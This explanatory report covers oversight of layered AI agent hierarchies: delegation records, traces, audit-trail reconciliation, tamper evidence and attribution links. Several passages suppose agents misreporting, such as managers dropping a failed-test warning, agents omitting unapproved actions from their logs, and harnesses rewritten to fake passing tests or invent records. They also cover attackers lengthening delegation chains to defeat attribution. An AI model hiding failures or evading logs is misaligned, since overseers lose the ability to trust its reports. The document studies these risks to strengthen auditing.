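# Governing Hierarchies of AI Agents: Oversight and Audit Trails Across Layers

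## How layered systems of AI agents are organized

In a hierarchy of AI agents, some agents assign work to others and collect the results. A person or organization at the top, called the *principal*, gives an order, and agents one or more levels below carry it out. The best-documented examples come from software development, though a mining company is testing one. Governing such a hierarchy means limiting what its agents may do and being able to find out afterwards what they did and on whose orders.

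### Agents, tool calls and orchestrators

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action, until it reaches its goal or a limit. The model by itself produces only text, so it needs a *tool* to change a file or query a database. A tool is software that performs the action when the model requests it in a fixed format. A request and its result together are a *tool call*.

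*Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) describes EI2ROC, a system that answers questions from control-room staff at a site of the mining company Eramet. A tool call in EI2ROC has three steps. First, the model writes structured text that names the tool and supplies its inputs, such as a machine and a date range. A separate program then translates this text and runs the matching service. Finally, the service returns a structured result with figures, a suspected cause and supporting evidence. Before the model receives the result, the system checks the result's format and the agent's permissions and adds a log entry.

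An *orchestrator* is any agent or program that assigns work to other agents. Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a bank processing loan applications. The orchestrator divides the work on each application into data extraction, risk assessment, compliance review and fraud screening, and attaches the relevant lending rules and risk thresholds. It assigns these tasks to specialized agents, which work in parallel when their tasks don't depend on each other. It then checks their outputs against a set format before merging them, and can have a failed step run again.

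Two standards cover most of the traffic among agents and tools. The Model Context Protocol specifies how an agent calls a tool, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol specifies how one agent asks another to do work (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*).

### One order, down and back up

A hypothetical company that makes invoicing software runs 64 AI agents in three layers. At the top, one *program agent* sets goals and settles conflicts. Below it, three *manager agents* run four *production lines* each. A production line is a repeatable sequence of tasks that produces one kind of product, such as software changes or reports. Each of the twelve lines has five *task agents*, for a total of sixty. Each task agent carries out one piece of work and has no agents below it. The production lines are groupings of work, not agents, so they don't count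 as a layer.

Suppose a new tax rule takes effect next month, and the head of product orders the program agent to make the software comply. The program agent turns the order into three goals, one for each manager: change the software, test it, and update the manuals and customer reports. The first manager's lines of work cover the database, the tax calculation, the web pages and the phone app. The manager assigns the function that rounds the tax to one task agent on the calculation line, and permits that agent to edit a single folder but not to release anything. A *delegation record* is the entry that records who gave which task to whom, with what authority and limits.

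The task agent reads the file, edits it, runs the tests, finds that one fails and edits again. The ordered record of these steps, including every tool call and its result, is the agent's *trace*. The agent then sends its manager the changed file and a paragraph about the work. The manager merges this with the output of its other nineteen task agents and writes a report for the program agent. The program agent combines three such reports into one answer for the head of product.

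Suppose each of the 60 task agents makes 40 tool calls, for a total of 2,400. The managers receive 60 reports on those calls, the program agent receives three, and the head of product receives one. If a task agent's report mentions a test that still fails for refunds, its manager or the program agent can leave that out before any person reads it.

### Pipelines, groups of equals and markets

In a *pipeline*, work passes from agent to agent in a fixed order, and no agent in the chain has authority over the next. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the manual for the coding agent Claude Code, gives an example in which a reviewing agent finds slow code and an optimizing agent then fixes it. A main agent passes the reviewer's results to the optimizer, so the pipeline sits inside a hierarchy, as the production lines of the invented company do.

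In a *group of equals*, no agent assigns work. The agents share a list or a file, and each picks its own tasks. In a *market*, a matching process allocates the work. *Holos* (2026), a design for very large agent systems, has an orchestrator write out the tasks without naming who will do them. A step called "market dispatch" then ranks the available agents and matches each task to a suitable one. Systems commonly mix these arrangements. Anthropic also offers teams in which a lead agent assigns tasks, but its teammates message one another directly and the user can talk to any of them without going through the lead.

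*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Wilson Lin, an engineer at the coding-tool company Cursor, gives the fullest account of why builders settle on hierarchies. Cursor first gave all its agents the same role. They claimed tasks in a shared file and locked the file while they wrote to it. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them slowed to the output of two or three. Removing the locks exposed a worse problem, which was that the agents chose small, safe changes and none took on the hard parts. Cursor solved most of this by splitting the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out.

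Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, later attributed the advantage mainly to context, the text a model can take into account at one time. A lone agent on a large job has to keep track of both the overall goal and the immediate details, and over a long run it loses track of one or the other. A planner that never writes code keeps its context free of detail, and a worker that never plans can use all of its context for one narrow piece of the job. Dividing the roles can also reduce costs. When Cursor had its agents rebuild the database program SQLite from the manual alone, a strong planner with cheap workers cost $1,339, while one strong model in both roles cost $10,565 for similar quality.

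All of this comes from a company describing its own product, and it moved from agents working as equals to planners by trial and error, without a controlled comparison. The SQLite test did compare two versions of the system, and after four hours the newer one had passed 73 to 85% of a test suite and the older one 11 to 77%. But both versions had planners and workers, so the result is evidence for better coordination inside a hierarchy and doesn't show how much the hierarchy itself contributes.

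Layers also have drawbacks. In *What are hierarchical AI agents?*, an introduction from IBM, Belcic and Stryker warn that in long chains of command, reports may be out of date by the time they reach the top, while agents at the bottom keep following orders that no longer fit the situation.

### How many layers the systems of 2026 have

For oversight, the relevant count is the number of agents that give orders to other agents or take orders from them. The number of layers in a system's own description is a poor guide to this, because some designers count kinds of software and others count kinds of use.

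By that count, Cursor's system has at least three layers. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the version that built a web browser. A root planner, the equivalent of a program agent, holds the whole instruction and writes no code. Where it can divide its scope, it starts subplanners, which each take over one part and may start subplanners of their own. Each worker at the bottom changes its own copy of the code and sends one "handoff" to the planner that requested the task, describing the work, any concerns and any departures from the plan. The system ran for a week, made about 10 million tool calls and needed no human intervention once started. The browser was a research project that Cursor never meant for outside use. Cursor has since used the same kind of system internally to fix security flaws in open-source software and to extend the tests on its own code.

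Uber's software factory, which is in daily use, is flatter. More than 70% of the company's pull requests (proposed code changes) now come wholly or partly from agents, according to *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026). The "four layers" that Medisetty lists are types of agent use, from the most specialized to the most general, and no layer directs another. Within a working session, agents form two layers. A primary model splits up the task and evaluates the results, and cheaper subagents carry out the parts. Larger jobs pass from one agent to the next in a pipeline. In the example demonstrated in *Agentic SDLC at Uber* (Medisetty and Huda, 2026), an assistant called Cortana hands a feature's design to a coding agent called Minion, which writes a draft and checks that the feature works before the draft goes to the company's shared testing system.

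EI2ROC, the mining system, is designed with three tiers: an orchestrator, a set of specialist agents, and a tier that cleans and labels data. Guerin and colleagues make clear that in the trial of April to June 2026 the orchestrator could reach two specialists, one for equipment use and one for haulage cycles, so three agents in two layers did the reasoning. The trial was small, with several dozen questions and $19.63 in model costs. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), by contrast, calls its web research framework "two-layer" although it has three layers: a planner directs orchestrators, which direct workers.

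| System | Layers in its own description | Layers of agents | State of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's coding system (Lin) | no fixed number | three or more | week-long research run, later internal use |
| Uber's software factory (Medisetty) | four | two | daily use |
| EI2ROC (Guerin and colleagues) | three | two | trial at one mining site |
| *HTN-Orchestrate* | two | three | benchmark tests |

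Off-the-shelf products allow deeper trees than most of these. In Claude Code, agents can start other agents up to three layers below the main one, for four layers in total. OpenAI's coding agent Codex stops at two layers unless the user changes a setting. OpenAI's *Subagents* advises against changing it without a specific need, because deeper nesting can let one broad instruction set off repeated rounds of delegation and make costs hard to predict. Many customers may not build deep trees, however. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) cites studies of deployed systems on one platform, where the most common designs were a single orchestrator with workers and a router with workers. A router only identifies the type of request and passes it to the right agent.

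Most hierarchies have two layers, but three-layer ones exist, and one company has documented using them. The size of the invented company is realistic. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* mentions a project in which 64 copies of one Anthropic model wrote more than a million lines of code in 11 days. But none of the deployments above has the invented company's structure, with a permanent program agent over managers that each keep several standing lines. That arrangement is still mostly a proposal, like the tree of orchestrator, managers and workers in *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field. The top layer also doesn't have to be an agent. In the one-person software factory that Hua (2026) describes in *Beyond the Agent Harness*, ordinary scheduling software organizes the runs.

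### The tools of record-keeping

Any later account of what a hierarchy did has to start from records, and five simple devices make up most of them.

A *log* is a file in which a system records each event in order. Lin's team logged every agent message, system action and command output of the browser project and could replay whole sessions. An append-only log allows new entries but no changes to old ones.

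An *identifier* is a name that belongs to only one thing, so that entries in different logs can refer to the same agent or task. The service described in OpenAI's *Multi-agent* includes the agents above an agent in its name, so `/root/reviewer/tester` is an agent under `/root/reviewer`. Trace trees, which link every action to the instruction behind it, depend on names that stay unique across layers.

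In OpenAI's technical reference *Agents*, each agent's record includes an identifier and a creation time in whole seconds. That is precise enough to record when an agent was created, but it would be too coarse to show the order of changes in Cursor's newer system, which saved about 1,000 changes per second at its peak.

A *cryptographic hash* is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and even the smallest edit changes it. If the formula is sound, nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the manager in the invented company stores the hash of the tax file that its task agent delivered, anyone can later detect a swapped file by computing the hash again and comparing the results.

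A *digital signature* ties a file to a signer. The signer computes it from the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file, but not that the contents are true, since an agent can sign a false report. It also matters who has access to the secret key. Hua's setup signs test receipts outside the closed environment where the agent works, so that the agent cannot vouch for itself, but Hua concedes that the checks still share a machine and a user account with the publishing step.

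### A partial view at every layer

Good records from one part of a hierarchy do not account for the whole, because the system deliberately limits what information each agent receives. In Cursor's system, a worker receives its task but nothing about the larger project, and the root planner is not told whether an agent has picked up a task or which one. A Claude Code subagent normally starts without the main conversation and returns only a summary. Agents in different organizations can share even less. The Agent-to-Agent protocol lets an agent accept work without disclosing its plans, tools or instructions. This suits firms that want to protect their methods, but Xiong and colleagues point out that it makes errors harder to trace and liability harder to assign.

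If Lin's explanation is right, these gaps are also why hierarchies work, because each agent does its part well by holding so little information about the rest. The hypothetical company's head of product receives only one report. If the software then overcharges customers on refunds, the company has to find the edit responsible among 2,400 tool calls, the chain of orders that led to it, and where the warning about the failed test was dropped. Someone must be able to give that full account, even though no agent in the hierarchy has it.

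## What it means for audit trails to reconcile

*Reconciliation* of agents' records means matching the records of different layers with one another and with the actual state of the world, and explaining every difference. To trace the refund error, the invented company has to compare records from several layers, and at first they won't match. Accountants have the same problem every month. A firm's books and its bank statement rarely show the same balance, because a cheque hasn't cleared or somebody entered a payment twice, so the bookkeeper goes through the items until they have found the cause of every difference.

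Comparing totals is not enough to show whether two audit trails reconcile. Two totals can differ and both be right if one manager closed its report an hour before the other. They can also be equal because two errors cancel.

### Orders, reports and changes

For audit trails to reconcile, three kinds of record have to agree. Delegation records show what agents were told to do. Traces, and the reports that agents write from them, show what the agents claim to have done. Records kept elsewhere, such as a repository's history of file changes or a mail server's list of deliveries, provide evidence of what actually changed.

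In the tax job, the manager orders an edit to the rounding function, the task agent reports the edit, and the repository holds a new version of the file. If the new version is missing, the agent claimed work it didn't do. If the report is missing, the manager doesn't know about the edit. If the order is missing, an agent changed the company's product without instructions.

An auditor has to compare the log and the repository in both directions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows two terms from financial auditing. *Occurrence* means that the recorded events happened, and *completeness* means that every event was recorded. Looking up each log entry in the repository tests only occurrence. To test completeness, an auditor has to start from the repository and look for each change in the log.

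*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) turns this into an exact rule for the software that executes an agent's actions. *D* lists the differences between the files before and after a run, and *S* lists the actions that the log marks as approved and successfully carried out. Each entry gives only an operation and a target, such as "overwrite, tax file". The log passes if *D* = *S* as multisets, meaning that the same pairs occur the same number of times, in any order.

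The rule exposes a change that nobody approved, a log entry for a change that never happened, an approved action that silently failed, and a change that landed on the wrong file. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) adds an action that the log marks as failed although part of it went through. But records can reconcile fully even when the work is bad, because the rule does not check content. An agent with permission to overwrite the tax file can write the wrong rate into it and still pass. It can also read confidential data and send it out through a channel that neither list covers.

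### Five conditions

A rule for one run doesn't yet cover a hierarchy, where orders pass down through several agents and reports are condensed on the way up. The records of a hierarchy reconcile when five conditions hold:

1. Every action has exactly one parent order.
2. Every order has a recorded outcome.
3. Nothing counts twice.
4. Totals agree between layers, after adjustment for known causes such as a cut-off time.
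5. All records refer to the same versions of the rules and tasks.

An order's parent is the order that authorized it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, use separate graphs to record who passed authority to whom and where content came from. The new tax rate may come from a ministry's website, but the order to put it into the software comes from the manager. If a web page could count as a parent, anyone who planted text on it could give orders. Surapani and colleagues also point out that lines of delegation can merge, which makes the rule of one parent per order harder to apply. When two managers want the same change, a workable convention is for the program agent to issue one new order that refers to both requests.

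An outcome can be completed, failed, cancelled, handed over, still open or unknown. An empty field is none of these.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, avoids double counts by giving separate identifiers to each task, each attempt at it and each effect on an outside system. One task may need three attempts and produce one change, so the counts can differ even when nothing has gone wrong.

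The condition on versions catches errors that counting records cannot. Jarmak describes tests that pass against a copy of the code that is three merges out of date. In the invented company, the calculation line might work from a draft of the tax rule while the testing line uses the final text. The counts would match, because every task would have an order, an outcome and a change, but the software would charge the wrong tax.

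### Logging, monitoring, tamper evidence and replay

Reconciliation depends on logs, which often record too little. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between recording an action and keeping enough detail to reconstruct it. A log that lists a database call without the query or the returned data records the action but omits much of the detail needed to reconstruct it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) accordingly treats audit records as evidence for auditors and investigators, with its own requirements, rather than as ordinary logs with a compliance label.

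Monitoring checks a system while it runs and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It can stop a runaway agent within minutes, but it may miss a single change made without an order among a few hundred ordinary ones.

Tamper evidence is the property people most often mistake for reconciliation. In a *hash chain*, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so a later edit to any entry breaks the chain. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by a coding agent's *harness*, the program that runs the agent's tool calls and writes down what happened. They then made the harness write false records during the run, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain verified on all 28 because nobody had changed the record after the harness wrote it.

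Zhao proves the general point that a log cannot show that every action was approved if the agent can leave actions out of it. In one possible week, an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In another, it sends the same two emails and a third without approval, which it leaves out of its log. The logs are identical, including their signatures, so any rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both weeks. Either "all approved" or "not all approved" would be wrong about one of them, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

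Replay means running a recorded session again, step by step. It helps explain why an agent did something, but it leaves out any step missing from the record. Replaying the session of the agent that edited the rounding function could reproduce the failed refund test. Somebody would still have to compare the session with the manager's report to find out that the manager left the failure out.

### The matching procedure

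The conditions lead to a procedure of eight steps.

1. Fix the scope before opening any record: which lines, which period, which versions of the rules, and what counts as one task and one change.
2. Collect each record from the system that wrote it, and check that it covers the whole period.
3. Group log entries by task, so that all attempts at one task form one group.
4. Match each group to its order and to its change.
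5. List everything left over, on both sides.
6. Give each leftover a cause, together with the entry that proves it. If no entry does, leave it open.
7. Derive each layer's total from the one below, using only the causes found.
8. Correct mistakes with new entries, never by editing old ones, and carry late items into the next period.

Auditors should set the scope before they see the records, because otherwise they could pick a definition that the records happen to satisfy. Zhao likewise requires that any claim be set before an audit tests it.

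Records are easy to match when they all contain the same task identifier, and harder to match when systems drop it. Acharya (2026), in *The Two-Ledger Model*, proposes a sequence of methods for the related problem of matching AI model charges to the customer orders that caused them. The system tries trace identifiers first, then metadata in the protocols between agents and tools, then business keys such as an order number. As a last resort, it estimates a match from timing, agent and type of work. Each entry records the method used and the confidence in the match. Charges below a set confidence go into a common pool, because a forced match would corrupt the figures for the order that received it.

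Sometimes two records contradict each other. For these cases, Jarmak requires a predetermined ranking of which record has authority over which fact. The company might decide to use the repository to determine whether a change exists and the delegation record to determine who ordered it.

Leaving an item open is a legitimate result. Suppose a storage failure destroys an hour of delegation records, and a change from that hour has no recorded order. The order may or may not have existed, so Zhao would call the case undecidable and report the lost log as a separate fault. Confirming that every change had an order requires evidence that covers every change, while one proven exception is enough to refute it.

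### A week with 246 completions

Suppose the hypothetical company keeps its code, tests and manuals in one repository, and every finished task should produce exactly one change. At the end of a week, the logs of the twelve lines contain 246 completions, the managers' reports add up to 240, and the repository holds 243 changes.

| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completions in the line logs | | 246 |
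| Retries logged twice | 246 − 4 | 242 distinct tasks |
| Tasks finished after the managers' cut-off | 242 − 2 | 240 tasks reported |
| One change claimed by two lines | 242 − 1 | 241 declared changes |
| Changes that no line declared | 241 + 2 | 243 changes in the repository |

Grouping by task removes the four duplicates. In each case, a line reran a finished task and logged a second completion, though the repository holds only one change for that task. Two more tasks ended after the managers had closed their reports, which accounts for the managers' figure.

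The repository's figure can also be traced from the 242 tasks. Two of them, one from the calculation line and one from the line for web pages, point to the same edit, which happened to do both jobs, so the 242 tasks account for only 241 changes. The repository also contains two changes that appear in no line's log, which brings its total to 243.

The trails are not yet reconciled, even though the totals now match, because labeling the two changes "undeclared" doesn't explain them. An employee may have fixed something by hand, an agent may have worked outside its orders, or a log may have lost an entry. Zhao constructs a similar case in which a mail server lists four emails from an agent's account and the agent's signed log lists three. The case stays open until another record shows who sent the fourth. Likewise, each of the two changes must be traced to a parent order or found never to have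 had one. If a change never had one, the first condition has failed.

The difference of three between 240 and 243 comes from five items: two late tasks, one shared change and two undeclared changes. With only one undeclared change, the repository would have held 242 changes, the same as the number of distinct tasks. A check of totals would then have passed despite the shared change and the undeclared one. The procedure therefore matches items before adding them up.

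None of the three totals includes orders that nobody carried out. To find those orders, an auditor has to check each delegation record for a missing outcome.

### Four hard cases

Audit trails can fail to reconcile because their clocks disagree. Suppose the calculation line's clock runs three minutes behind its manager's, and the week closes at 18:00. If a task finishes at 18:01 by the manager's clock, the line logs it at 17:58 and counts it this week, while the manager counts it next week. Matching by identifier still works because it doesn't use the time, so only the cut-off needs a rule, such as using the manager's time of receipt. A task that was merely late must appear in the next report, so if the two late tasks in the example never do, timing wasn't the cause.

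Two lines sometimes share a resource. When one edit completes a task in each line, one order becomes the parent, and the other task's outcome refers to the existing change. When two lines edit the same file on different days, comparing Monday's version with Friday's shows one difference where there were two changes, so the auditor needs the full history. Shared costs are harder still, because no record can show which line "used" the idle hours of a test server. Acharya's answer is to state openly how these costs are divided, since that choice determines whether every piece of work looks expensive in a quiet month.

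When a task moves between managers, both may report it as complete, or each may treat it as the other's and neither reports it. Jarmak's remedy is an *ownership epoch*, a number that goes up whenever work passes to a different executor and stays the same for an ordinary retry. The repository accepts a change only if it carries the current number. The repository must check this itself, because the first agent may still be running without having been notified of the handover. The records list the first manager's outcome as "handed over" and the second's as "completed", so the task is counted once.

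The head of product cancels the phone app's part of the tax job after an agent has changed the app and emailed customers about it. Cancelling changes the order's status but doesn't reverse either effect, so the records reconcile only if the outcome lists both effects and what became of them. The company can undo the change to the app, but the undoing is itself an action with its own parent order, and it adds one to the count of changes. Comparing the app before the change with the app after the undoing would show neither action. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* classes a sent email as irreversible because the software can't restore the earlier state by itself, so the email has to stay in the records as an accepted effect of a cancelled order.

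### Differences that appear only higher up

If a manager ran a single line, the manager's total should equal that line's total, apart from retries, late tasks and lost entries. With four lines, differences can also arise when two lines claim the same change, when a task moves between lines and is counted in both, or when two lines work from different versions of the same instruction. None of these differences can be seen from inside one line, because each log can be correct on its own.

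Undeclared changes can be identified only at program level. If the first manager finds a change in the repository that none of its own lines declared, another manager's line most likely made it. Only someone with the declarations of all twelve lines can establish that no line declared the change. A comparison across the whole program is also needed to find tasks lost between managers and to detect when managers use different cut-off times or versions of the tax rule.

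An omission by the program agent is harder to find than any of these. Suppose the head of product's order covered refunds, but the program agent left them out of all three goals. Every line and every manager could still reconcile with no open items. Someone would find the gap only by comparing the three goals with the original order, and by Zhao's reasoning they should use a copy of the order that the program agent didn't write.

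### How engineers test records against the world

Jarmak starts with a common accident in which an agent opens a pull request, but its process dies before it can record having done so. The scheduler finds an unfinished task and assigns it again, which produces a second pull request for the same change. A better model can't prevent this, because the failure happens after the agent has acted and before the action is recorded. Jarmak proposes marking such work as "unknown external state" and making somebody responsible for finding out what happened. An agent's statement that it has finished would count only as a reason to check. These rules come from decades of work on distributed computer systems. The software companies Jarmak cites have arrived at similar designs, but nobody has compared these designs experimentally with the alternatives.

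The best experimental evidence is from Dai and colleagues, who kept a second record outside the harness. It logged all traffic between harness and model, every process started and every file changed. A mechanical check compared the two records in both directions. In the strictest test, the team fixed the check's rules before 84 new runs, then altered copies of the resulting records in 66 places. The check reported 64 of the alterations, and its search for invented material flagged none of the 84 originals. The check's accuracy depends heavily on its rules. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, until the team added exemptions for text that harnesses legitimately write themselves.

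The outside record also exposed a real fault in SWE-agent, a widely used harness, which had dropped some of the model's replies on 19 of 28 runs. SWE-agent's own records showed no sign of this. Reading one record carefully was a poor substitute for comparing it with a second. Of three AI models, the one best at telling altered records from unaltered ones noticed 49% of alterations, and a human panel noticed 37%.

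One of their experiments resembles the refund error. The team set up a harness to change a failing test result into a passing one before it reached the model or the record. The log of model traffic therefore contained the same false result. The log of processes had kept the test program's exit code, which showed the failure in all 11 runs where the test had failed. So the record of what happened in the world has to come from where the action took place, not from a second copy of the conversation.

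*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* reports that its multiset rule produced no false alarms and no misses in 27,000 simulated runs. This confirms that the software implements the rule, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the experimenters injected exactly the four faults that the rule catches by definition. Neither experiment included a manager's summary of other agents' work, so applying the results for one agent's record to the totals of a hierarchy is still an extrapolation.

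Acharya's work on costs comes closest to reconciling totals. For each provider and billing period, Acharya subtracts the total price of the model calls in the company's own records from the amount billed, then splits the difference into outdated prices, timing, idle shared capacity and spending with no record behind it. In an invented example, a 7.4% difference breaks down into 1.1%, 0.8%, 1.5% and 4.0%, and the 4.0% comes from a team paying a model provider directly with a company card. This unrecorded spending is the counterpart of the two undeclared changes. In a simulation, the method recovered planted unrecorded spending to within 0.24 percentage points and kept more than 99% of costs covered even when no trace identifiers survived. But Acharya chose the simulation's parameters instead of measuring them, and high coverage doesn't mean that every match was right.

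### What the tracing and provenance standards supply

Three public standards cover parts of this work. *Trace Context* (2021), from the web standards body W3C, defines a short line of data that travels with each request from one program to another. The line contains a version number, an identifier for the whole trace, an identifier for the calling request, and a set of flags. Each program passes on the trace identifier and replaces the caller's request identifier with its own, so that software can later assemble the requests into a tree. All the work that follows from the head of product's order could share one trace identifier.

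The fields hold no time, outcome or limit of authority. The standard is meant for analyzing and debugging software, for which a sample of traces is often enough. It lists recording one trace in a hundred as one technique, which would capture two or three of the company's 246 completions. A program that can't parse the incoming line may also restart the trace under a new identifier, which splits the tree in two. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) describes traces as "often broken".

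OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting such data, provides a shared vocabulary. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans (timed operations within a trace) for creating an agent, invoking an agent or workflow, and executing a tool. The conventions are still in "Development" status, so the names can change.

W3C PROV, a 2013 standard, describes where things came from. It has *entities* such as a file, *activities* such as an edit, and *agents*, which can be people or software, linked by relations such as "was generated by" and "was derived from". *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, builds on PROV and OpenTelemetry but finds that they don't fully capture messages between agents or changes of state in outside systems, both of which are needed to reconcile audit trails across a hierarchy. According to *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous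 AI Agents* (2026), an extension called PROV-AGENT adapts PROV's vocabulary to AI agents in scientific work.

*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) notes that these standards define the format and meaning of what a system should capture, but leave open whether the result is sufficient as evidence. None of the standards contains a rule for comparing two accounts of the same week.

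The 2021 version of Trace Context was still the current finished standard in August 2026. A second version was a candidate in August 2025, when W3C expected to complete it by the end of that year. A companion standard called Baggage, which lets programs attach custom properties to a request, was also a candidate then. A company could use Baggage to send an order number with every call, and Acharya's design does something similar with a business transaction number. Any system along the way can still drop the number, and matching then has to rely on business keys or estimates. Acharya also proposes a signed token that each agent extends when it delegates, for auditors who don't want to rely on whoever keeps the records.

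## Records that link every action to the order behind it

An auditor can find an action's parent order only if the record of the action links back to it. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a framework for controlling AI agents in regulated work, with records designed to provide such links. The name stands for state, action space, reward and constraints, which users must specify for each system. Every entry in a SARC trace must include an *attribution tuple*, six fields that identify who asked for the action, who carried it out and under what limits.

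### Six fields for one edit

Besanson writes the tuple as ⟨P, planner, executor, tool, auth, C_eval⟩. When the task agent in the invented company edits the function that rounds the tax, the entry might look like this:

| Field | What it holds | Entry for the edit |
|---|---|---|
| P | the call chain, from the original principal down to the acting agent | head of product, program agent, manager 1, task agent 7 |
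| planner | the agent that selected the action | task agent 7 |
| executor | the agent that issued the tool call | task agent 7 |
| tool | the tool it called | file editor |
| auth | the authority that all members of the chain have in common | edit files in the tax folder |
| C_eval | the rules that the system checked for this call, with the results | file is in the tax folder: yes; no other line has locked it: yes |

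Task agent 7 is both the planner and the executor here because it worked out the edit itself. If the manager had dictated the new line of code, the manager would be the planner, and anyone investigating a wrong tax amount would start with the manager. The last field lists only the checks that ran, so an auditor can compare it with the list of required checks to see whether the system skipped any.

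Each name in the chain has to identify a single agent. The company's sixty task agents may all run on the same model, so an entry that named only the model could refer to any of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore lists an identifier for each running agent and a log of the full chain of execution among the basic controls for agents that work across organizations.

The tuple doesn't record the time, the result or the task. If manager 1 gives task agent 7 the rounding function in the morning and an unrelated repair in the afternoon, the call chain is the same for both. The format for ordinary logs of traffic between agents in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes all three, along with the permissions used and an identifier for the whole workflow, which would tie the edit directly to the tax job. But each entry names only the calling agent and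 the called agent and refers to the caller's own task. To find out who stood between manager 1 and the head of product, an auditor has to follow these references from log to log, and one lost log leaves a gap in the chain.

### The trace tree

SARC links each action to its task through a *trace tree*, in which each agent's trace is attached to the order that started it. When an orchestrator delegates work, SARC first creates a *dispatch node*, which serves as a delegation record. This node holds the call chain, the task, the receiving agent and that agent's authority, and is placed under the node for the order that the orchestrator itself received. The receiving agent then does the work and returns a trace with a tuple for every action. SARC attaches this trace to the dispatch node, a step for which Besanson's algorithm specifies "do not summarize". If the receiving agent is also an orchestrator,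 the same steps repeat one level down.

The tax job produces a tree with the head of product's order at the root, three dispatch nodes for the managers below it, and sixty for the task agents below those. Each of the 2,400 tool calls is attached to a task agent's node. An investigator can trace the faulty edit back to the original order in three steps and read the instruction at each step. The morning's edit and the afternoon's repair are under different nodes, so an investigator can tell them apart.

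Besanson insists on attaching each trace to its own dispatch node rather than to the root. If all sixty traces were attached directly to the root, the file would still include every action but wouldn't show which manager had ordered it.

### Attribution dilution

Besanson uses the term *attribution dilution* for a failure of deep hierarchies. Every action is logged under an agent's name, but after several handoffs nobody can work out how the action relates to what the principal asked for. Besanson calls such a trace "technically complete but governance-illegible".

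In an example from *Auditable Agents*, agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log shows B's call, but not that the task came from A or that the system picked the add-on during the run. *Auditable Agents* measures this problem with *attribution completeness*, the share of actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain of responsibility. Suppose the invented company keeps only ordinary logs and loses one manager's delegation records. That manager's twenty task agents made 800 of the 2,400 calls, so completeness falls to 67%, even though every call is still logged under the right agent's name.

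Few organizations seem able to trace every agent action to the order behind it. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. Some of the other 72% may well be able to do so in some of them.

A trace tree reduces dilution but may not stop someone from causing it deliberately. In some systems, agents decide as they work how many more agents to involve. Besanson points out that an attacker who can influence this decision could add handoffs until the chain is too long to interpret, but does not resolve the problem.

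### Why nobody can add the link afterwards

Companies already keep many logs, but software cannot in general use them to work out the parent orders later if no field identifies the order. Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove this in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*. Even if the entries record agents, tools, times and which call led to which, they can be divided between two orders in more than one way, and the log is identical under each division. A method that reads only the log therefore cannot determine which division is correct.

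Stated this way, the result is almost obvious. The example printed with it fails because it divides six actions first by trace and then by tool, and both methods put the same three actions under the same order. Moving one action to the other order fixes it. The proof is still useful because it covers tracing as well as plain logs, and an engineer would probably look to tracing for the missing link. A trace can show that reading the rounding file led to editing it. But if task agent 7 had two orders open at the time, the trace doesn't show which one covered the edit. One order can also cover calls with no causal connection, such as two parallel searches.

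Numbering each working session doesn't solve this, because several agents working on one order produce several sessions, a retry may open another, and a plain number can't show that one order grew out of another. Adding an order number to every call comes closer, but Mishra and Sharad argue that it also needs rules about who may issue numbers and what a missing number means. Without such rules, an action that nobody ordered looks the same as one whose number was lost. The two undeclared changes in the company's week of 246 completions could be either. In Mishra and Sharad's design, a gateway between the agents and their tools attaches the order to each call as it happens.

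*How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) measured how much linked records help to identify the agent that caused an incident. It staged incidents in groups of agents, then compared the logs that the agents' communication protocols produce by themselves with records that link each role, handover, use of a result and consequence. The F1 score, which combines the share of culprits found with the share of accusations that were right, averaged 29.7% with the protocol logs and 95.5% with the linked records over 15 combinations of protocol and risk. The benchmark's designers also designed the linked records, so a company shouldn't expect a gain of that size from its own logs.

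*Auditable Agents* reports experiments that partly recovered who was responsible when the usual logs were missing. This can help an investigator after an accident, but it can't show that every action had an order behind it.

### Protecting the link from forgery

Because SARC's tuple is only text, anyone who can write to the trace could replace manager 1 with manager 2. *Auditable Agents* ranks the protection of records in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only signatures let an outsider check a record without relying on the system that produced it. But designs on the same level can resist different attackers.

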